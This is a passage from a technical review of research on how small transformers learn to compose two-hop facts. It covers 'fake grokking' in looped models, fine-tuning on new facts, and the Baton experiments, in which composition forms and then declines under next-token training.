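In another run, He and colleagues added only the IO examples. Accuracy on the test questions again rose long after the model had fitted its training set, so the curve looked like grokking. But the right answers no longer coincided with a readable bridge in the middle layers. The researchers call this "fake grokking" and argue that a late rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has formed the two-step circuit.

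| Added examples | What a test question amounts to | Accuracy | Readable bridge in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | OO | stable after 1 million steps | yes |
| OI and IO | II | high within 300,000 steps | yes |
| IO only | OI | rises late | no |

The second column applies the definitions used for standard transformers. With only IO examples added, the model has been trained on the step from Beth to Fenwick but never on continuing from "Carl, teacher". Standard transformers also learn this case late, in Phase III, so a late rise is expected here. The missing bridge is unexpected, because the logit lens finds almost every bridge in Phase III.

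The "fake grokked" model did about as well on these questions as the others, according to He and colleagues, so it must still use the single fact "Carl, teacher, Beth" in some form. Information about Beth may travel in a form that the logit lens can't decode, as in the models that Ye and colleagues and Chang and colleagues trained without the relevant single facts, or it may appear in a layer where He and colleagues didn't count it. Patching the state at r1 would show whether the answer depends on that state.

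The name "fake" may be too strong, but the run shows that two models with similar accuracy can differ internally. This difference also mattered when He and colleagues taught the models new facts. They acknowledge that they tried only a few ways of adding data because a single run could take more than a million steps. The conditions that produce this outcome are therefore still unclear.

### Teaching a trained model new facts

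If long training gives a model a general rule for composing facts, the rule should apply to a new fact as soon as the model has learned it. He and colleagues created 2,000 new facts by giving existing entities relations they had not had before. They then continued training the model on the new facts, 8,000 of the old ID facts, and every composition of those old facts, but no composition that used a new fact. By a rough count, the compositions add 32,000 examples, or four per old fact.

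Suppose two of the new facts are that Greta's dentist is Beth and that Beth's landlord is Kai. The models that recovered bridges did well on "Where was Greta's dentist born?". They could often find Beth from the new fact, and then completed the familiar second hop immediately. They failed on "Who is the landlord of Anna's mother?", whose second hop is new, although they still found Beth. To answer such questions, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples with the new facts. The "fake grokked" model memorized the new facts but didn't learn to compose them with old ones.

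The failure in the second hop is surprising because the layers that learned "Beth, landlord, Kai" also run in the later loops, which should prevent it. The most likely explanation is the mismatch found in *DiscoLoop*. Fine-tuning teaches the new fact from Beth's token, but the hidden state for Beth is still too different from the token for the same lookup to work. If so, a million steps had made the two forms interchangeable only for the facts in the training set. The small share of old facts in the fine-tuning data might also have disturbed the second hop, although that hop still worked for familiar facts.

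Niu's editing experiment suggests that even the first hop isn't always so flexible. Niu changed one ID fact at a time by altering a few weights, for example so that the model would name a different mother for Anna. In the looped model, the edit always changed the answer to the single-fact question, but two-hop answers matched the edited fact in only 4 to 30% of cases, depending on the random seed. In the model with different layers and a shared memory, they matched it in 71 to 96%.

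Both results can be true. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights over many steps, so the state at "dentist" may come to take the form that other facts about Beth produce. A direct edit only has to change the name the model outputs, and it can do that without producing a state the second hop can use.

### Replacing stored answers or adding facts

The two accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for composed questions in the training set. If a two-step circuit replaces stored answers, disturbing the bridge should have little effect on these questions early in training and a large effect later. If the path for ID facts exists early in training, disturbing the bridge should matter soon after the model has fitted its training set, and further training should change little except for OOD facts.

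He and colleagues measured the stages on OO questions, so their experiments can't show which prediction is right. They also chose a φ of 18 to make the circuit form quickly. If their model learned II questions as early as a standard transformer does at that ratio, any displacement would be over before they could see much of it.

Looped models trained with fewer compositions do show signs of displacement. In *DiscoLoop*, the researchers read the model's answer after only the first loop. Early in training, this answer was right for nearly all composed training questions, while accuracy on new questions stayed near zero, which suggests that the model had stored the answers. Later, just as accuracy on new questions rose, accuracy on the training questions after the first loop collapsed, ending at 8.8%. The model still answered every training question correctly after both loops, so it had changed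 how it answered questions it already knew. That is hard to describe as adding facts to an existing path. The model of Kohli and colleagues provides similar evidence, since in its first stage it gave right answers without a reliable bridge.

For OO questions, He and colleagues have the better description. The training set contains no composed answers that use OOD facts, so the model has stored none for the two-step circuit to replace. When the last stage begins, the model already answers nearly all new II questions by some general method, and the last stage extends that method to more facts. Phase III in standard transformers looks similar, because the states from OOD facts join a cluster that the ID facts have already formed.

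Both accounts can hold, for different kinds of question. Displacement explains why the model learns to answer II questions late when φ is moderate, and integration describes its later success on OI and OO questions. Integration doesn't explain what causes that success, but the efficiency argument may. A looped model could answer II questions by storing each ID fact in two forms. For a fact about Beth, one form would start from her token and the other from the hidden state that represents her. That would take 78,000 items, as in a standard transformer. If the two forms became alike, 40,000 would be enough, and the model could use OOD facts in the second hop without any practice at composing them. Weight decay should favour this change. If this is right, stronger weight decay should bring OO success sooner even at φ = 18, where the model learns to answer II questions early anyway.

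The evidence that two models "follow the same path" is also weaker than it sounds. He and colleagues infer the path from a readable bridge that accompanies a right answer, but the model may not use that bridge. Even if it does, it may also have stored the answer. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained standard transformers on two-hop questions and gave 5% of the training questions wrong answers, which the models could learn only by memorizing. A linear probe could still find the bridge entity when the models gave these memorized answers. Removing the bridge from the hidden states made the models less likely to give those answers, although the effect was milder than on ordinary questions. These models memorized by building on the two-step computation they had already learned, whereas in grokking memorization comes first.

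A more precise comparison would train a looped model at a φ of about 7, save copies throughout training, and replace the bridge with a different entity in training questions, new II questions and OO questions. The strict form of patching would distinguish a computed answer from a stored one that only depends on the bridge.

As He and colleagues acknowledge, the integration account extends only partly to models without shared layers. A looped model can use an OOD fact in the second hop because the layers that perform that hop already store the fact. The upper layers of a standard transformer don't store it, so integration can work only for the first hop. This fits the success on OI questions and the failure on IO questions.

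## Training on every word: composition that appears and then fades

Most of the experiments so far train a model only on the final token of each example, whereas language models learn to predict every token. For composed facts, this difference matters most where the model should identify the bridge entity. After "Anna's mother's", a model working in two steps needs to identify Beth, but it is trained to predict the next word, which is a relation such as "birthplace".

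Zhang and Chen trained small models both ways on the same sentences. They used the two-graph data from *DiscoLoop*, with 500 entities in each graph. Every entity has ten facts, so graphs A and B each contain 5,000 single facts and 50,000 two-hop chains. The training set contains all 10,000 single facts and 10,000 composed sentences, all from graph A. That is two compositions per graph-A fact, fewer than in any of the 2024 runs. Every fact is a short sentence in a fixed format:

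```
Single fact:    Anna 's mother is Beth .
Composed fact:  Anna 's mother 's birthplace is Delft .
```

The next-token loss averages the error over every token after the first, so a single fact has five targets and a composed one has seven. The answer-only loss keeps just the target after "is".

The test questions are 2,000 new compositions from graph A and 2,000 from graph B. No graph-B entity appears in any composed training sentence, so the model cannot answer graph-B questions using stored answers or a second hop that works only for practised bridges. Accuracy on graph B therefore measures C_gen alone.

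Ordinary models did badly on graph B under both losses. A standard eight-layer transformer and a plain looped one never exceeded 1.2% in 3,000 passes through the data, or 7.2% when the training set had twice as many composed sentences. With the larger set, the two losses gave different results on new graph-A questions instead. The standard transformer ended at 74% with the answer-only loss and 30% with the next-token loss, and the looped one at 100% and 15%. Next-token training therefore delays, or perhaps prevents, even the kind of success that comes first in the other experiments. Part of the gap may be because the answer is only one of seven targets in a composed sentence.

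### A model that passes on the bridge as a word

Zhang and Chen needed a model that learns general composition before they could test whether it survives next-token training, so they built Baton, a family of looped transformers that run the same four layers twice. Between the two passes, Baton converts the first pass's prediction into an average of all token embeddings, weighted by predicted probability. If the first pass gives Beth a probability close to 1, the second pass receives almost the same input as if the sentence had contained her name. This removes the mismatch that kept plain looped models from using a bridge they had already found.

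*DiscoLoop* introduced this conversion in a model of the same name and reports near-perfect accuracy on both graphs. Zhang and Chen ran their own version of that model 32 times, and it never exceeded 2% on graph B. They traced the failure to the position that produces the answer, where the model also feeds back its first-pass prediction. Once the first pass has stored the answer to a training question, the second pass can copy it without using the bridge. When they swapped in a wrong entity at that position, the model answered 99% of the composed training questions with that entity. When they trained two models without feedback at that position, accuracy on graph B reached 97% and 100%. They don't know which unreported training settings allowed the original runs to avoid the problem.

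Baton therefore prevents the answer position from reading its own first-pass prediction. In the main version, Baton-Q0, an extra hidden state at each position computes the bridge. This state starts from the word "is", as if the sentence had stopped at "Anna's mother is", and has no prediction target of its own. A simpler version, Baton-H, computes the bridge in the ordinary hidden state, which the next-token loss also trains to predict "birthplace".

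### Rise and decline

The table gives accuracy on graph-B questions, averaged over four to six runs. The peak is the highest average over any 250 consecutive passes through the data, and the final figure is the average over the last 500 passes.

| Model | Loss | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-Q0 | answer-only | 99% | 99% |
| Baton-Q0 | next-token | 78% | 49% |
| Baton-H | answer-only | 100% | 99% |
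| Baton-H | next-token | 0% | 0% |

Baton-Q0 learned to compose graph-B facts with both losses. It kept the ability with the answer-only loss but partly lost it with the next-token loss. Four of the six runs peaked between 89% and 98% before declining, while the other two reached only about 50%, and final accuracy ranged from 14% to 86%. Accuracy on new graph-A questions was still 100% at the end, so a test limited to practised entities would have missed the decline.

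The next-token loss can also prevent general composition from forming at all, as it did in Baton-H. When Zhang and Chen removed one target, the relation that follows "Anna's mother's", Baton-H reached 93% on graph B and then fell to 6%, so the change allowed general composition to form but did not make it last.

### Splitting the training signal into three parts

In these sentences, most words follow from the facts and the format. The next word is uncertain in only three places: after "Anna's", where any of her relations can follow; after "Anna's mother", where the sentence continues with "is" or "'s"; and after "Anna's mother's", where any of Beth's relations can follow. Zhang and Chen split the gradient at these places into three terms. For the score of each possible next word, the gradient is

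q − y = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − y)

Here q is the model's probability for the word, and y is 1 for the word that comes next and 0 for all others. The term p_train is the word's frequency after this context in the training set. The reference probability, p_ref, is the best prediction from a model that knows the facts but treats all entities alike.

Take the context "Anna's mother's", and suppose that two training sentences begin this way. One continues with "birthplace" and the other with "employer". Each of these words has a p_train of 1/2. Beth has ten relations, so each has a p_ref of 1/10. Suppose the model currently gives "birthplace" and "employer" a probability of 0.3 each and the other eight relations 0.05 each. For the sentence that continues with "birthplace", the terms are:

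| Next word | q − p_ref | p_ref − p_train | p_train − y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birthplace | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| employer | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| each of the other eight | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

Training raises a word's score where the number is negative and lowers it where the number is positive. The term q − p_ref moves the model towards equal probabilities for all ten relations. The term p_ref − p_train raises the scores of the two relations that happen to follow "Anna's mother's" in the training set, so it pushes the model to memorize which questions the training set asks. The term p_train − y is noise from seeing one sentence at a time. It cancels out over the two sentences, but it is nonzero on each one, even when the model predicts the training frequencies exactly.

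Memorizing lowers the loss substantially. Raising the probability of the right word from 1/10 to 1/2 lowers the loss on that word by log 5, or 1.61. Over the whole training set, reproducing the training frequencies lowers the loss by 2.03 per composed sentence. Of this, 1.37 comes from the relation after the bridge's description, and another 0.35 comes from learning that "is" always follows the description of a graph-B entity. Learning this rule about "is" looks like a plausible cause of the decline, because it teaches the model to treat the two graphs differently.

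Zhang and Chen tested these explanations by replacing the actual next word at the three uncertain places with a set of target probabilities. Training towards p_train removes the noise, and training towards p_ref removes the reward for memorizing as well. Baton-Q0 then had these accuracies on graph B:

| Target at the uncertain places | Terms that remain | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual next word | all three | 78% | 49% |
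| p_train | q − p_ref and p_ref − p_train | 93% | 73% |
| p_ref | q − p_ref | 93% | 58% |
| None (answer-only loss) | none | 99% | 99% |

The noise causes some of the decline, since five of the six runs ended at least 10 points higher without it. Removing the reward for memorizing didn't improve the results further. All six runs with p_ref targets still ended at least 10 points below their answer-only counterparts. The decline therefore doesn't depend on the model memorizing which questions are in the training set, although circuit competition would make memorization the most obvious explanation.

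With p_ref targets, the decline came from one target, the relation after "Anna's mother's". Without it, all six runs kept an accuracy of 99 to 100%. Adding only this target to answer-only training lowered the final average accuracy to 37%. But when the targets were the actual next words, dropping it raised the final average only from 49% to 61%, so the other targets must also contribute to the decline in ordinary next-token training. Zhang and Chen point out that natural text often follows the same pattern, mentioning an entity and then something about it.

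### The second hop fails while both facts remain

Suppose that in graph B, Ravi's boss is Mona and Mona's doctor is Ken. Late in training, Baton-Q0 can still complete "Ravi's boss is" and "Mona's doctor is", but it may no longer complete "Ravi's boss's doctor is".

At the end of training, the models recalled every fact in graph B. In 17 of the 18 runs that had targets at the uncertain places, the extra hidden state still found the right bridge for 86 to 100% of graph-B questions, and in the remaining run for 78%. Inserting the true bridge's embedding by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 points. Most of the loss in accuracy must therefore occur in the second hop, after the model has found Mona and passed her on.

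This differs from how standard transformers fail on OO questions, where the upper layers never stored the second fact. In Baton, the same layers that correctly complete "Mona's doctor is" should look up Mona's doctor in the second pass. These layers still store the fact but no longer retrieve it at the slot that holds Mona's embedding.

To find where accuracy was lost, Zhang and Chen read the model's answer just before the last feed-forward layer of the second pass. (A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, after attention has gathered information from the others.) Between passes 2,000 and 3,000 through the data, accuracy there fell from 50% to 32%, while the model's final accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. Most of the loss therefore occurs before that layer. At the end of training, the layer also turned 5% to 57% of correct graph-B answers into wrong ones, depending on the run,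 but almost no correct graph-A answers.

### Weight decay and the learning rate

The decline comes late in training, when weight decay has acted for a long time and the learning rate has fallen to a fraction of its peak. To test whether either causes the decline, Zhang and Chen resumed four Baton-Q0 runs with p_ref targets from the copies saved after 2,000 passes and trained them to 3,000 with one setting changed.

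| Change after 2,000 passes | Final accuracy on graph B in the four runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73%, 63%, 82%, 70% | 72% |
| No weight decay | 93%, 78%, 87%, 42% | 75% |
| Learning rate held constant | 88%, 78%, 80%, 67% | 78% |
| Larger ε in the optimizer | 83%, 76%, 79%, 89% | 82% |

The optimizer normally keeps its steps large even when gradients become small, and a larger ε reduces this effect. Raising ε, removing weight decay, and keeping the learning rate constant each helped in some runs, but none reliably stopped the decline. Without weight decay, one run ended 28 points lower than before. With a constant learning rate, accuracy in one run still fell from 89% to 53%. Zhang and Chen conclude that no single optimizer setting is the cause.

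For weight decay, this conclusion covers only the last third of training. By an estimate from the published learning rates, weight decay would have halved an unsupported weight eight or nine times before the branches began, and only once more afterwards. The test shows that the late decline can continue without further weight decay, but not whether earlier weight decay contributed to it. Testing that would require runs without weight decay from the start.

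### A general circuit that training does not keep

Under the efficiency account, C_gen should last once it has formed, as long as the training data stay the same. In Baton, both hops can use one copy of each fact, so C_gen needs to store only 10,000 items. A second hop that works only for practised bridges could need up to 5,000 more, and storing all the composed answers would add 10,000. By this count C_gen needs the least storage, yet the model partly loses it.

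The count may be a poor measure of efficiency here, because under the next-token loss the same layers must also predict which relation comes next, and keeping a general second hop alongside that task may take extra weight. Or the decline may be unrelated to efficiency. Zhang and Chen know which part of the computation fails and, for p_ref targets, which target drives the failure, but not how that target changes the second hop.

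More compositions didn't protect C_gen either, although they should make memorizing harder. When Zhang and Chen doubled the number of composed sentences, the average final accuracy of four runs fell from 52% to 29%. One run improved and another stayed the same, so this is weak evidence that extra compositions do harm, but there is no sign that they help.

Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking and then produced it in modular addition by cutting the training set below the critical size. In Baton-Q0, composition fades even though the training set never changes, and none of the accounts of circuit competition predicted a decline.

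A third version of the model, Baton-Q, shows how composition can fade without any change in the data. Its accuracy on graph B peaked at 85% and ended at 29%, even with the answer-only loss. In this version, the extra state writes its prediction one position earlier. For a single fact, the answer position can then copy the result of the first pass instead of looking up the fact itself. When Zhang and Chen replaced that result with a wrong entity, the model copied it for 24 to 43% of graph-B facts early in training and for at least 98% by the end. Composed sentences kept the direct lookup in use for graph A, but nothing did so for graph B, where it weakened. Blocking the copy raised the final average accuracy to 80%.

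Baton-Q0 has no such place to copy from, and its direct lookup of graph-B facts stayed strong under the next-token loss, so its decline must have another cause. Still, Baton-Q shows that a model can lose a general computation for some entities when their training examples no longer depend on it.

Answer-only training doesn't guarantee lasting composition in other designs either. When Zhang and Chen used rotary embeddings, a different way of encoding word positions, Baton-Q0 with the answer-only loss peaked at 99% but ended at 82% on average. The late success of looped transformers on OO questions also comes from answer-only training, so it is unknown whether it would last under the next-token loss.

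Saving copies of the model during training can preserve the ability. Zhang and Chen picked the best copy from each next-token run of Baton-Q0 using half of the graph-B questions, and these copies answered 53 to 99% of the other half correctly. Picking the best copy requires test questions about entities that the model has never seen in compositions, which are hard to find for a model trained on ordinary text.

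### Two-hop questions at 8 billion parameters

*Physics of Language Models* shows how little latent composition ordinary next-token training can produce, even in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. In its test, the model is given three people's birth years and told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. It must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Every other model stayed within five points of guessing, although all of them could repeat a birth year stated directly in the prompt at least 99% of the time. The result fits the idea that next-token training makes latent composition hard to learn.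 But it is weak evidence about the training phases, because the facts are in the prompt and the model has no stored answers that a two-step computation could displace. The two-hop scores also come only from finished models, so they can't show whether the ability had been stronger earlier in training.
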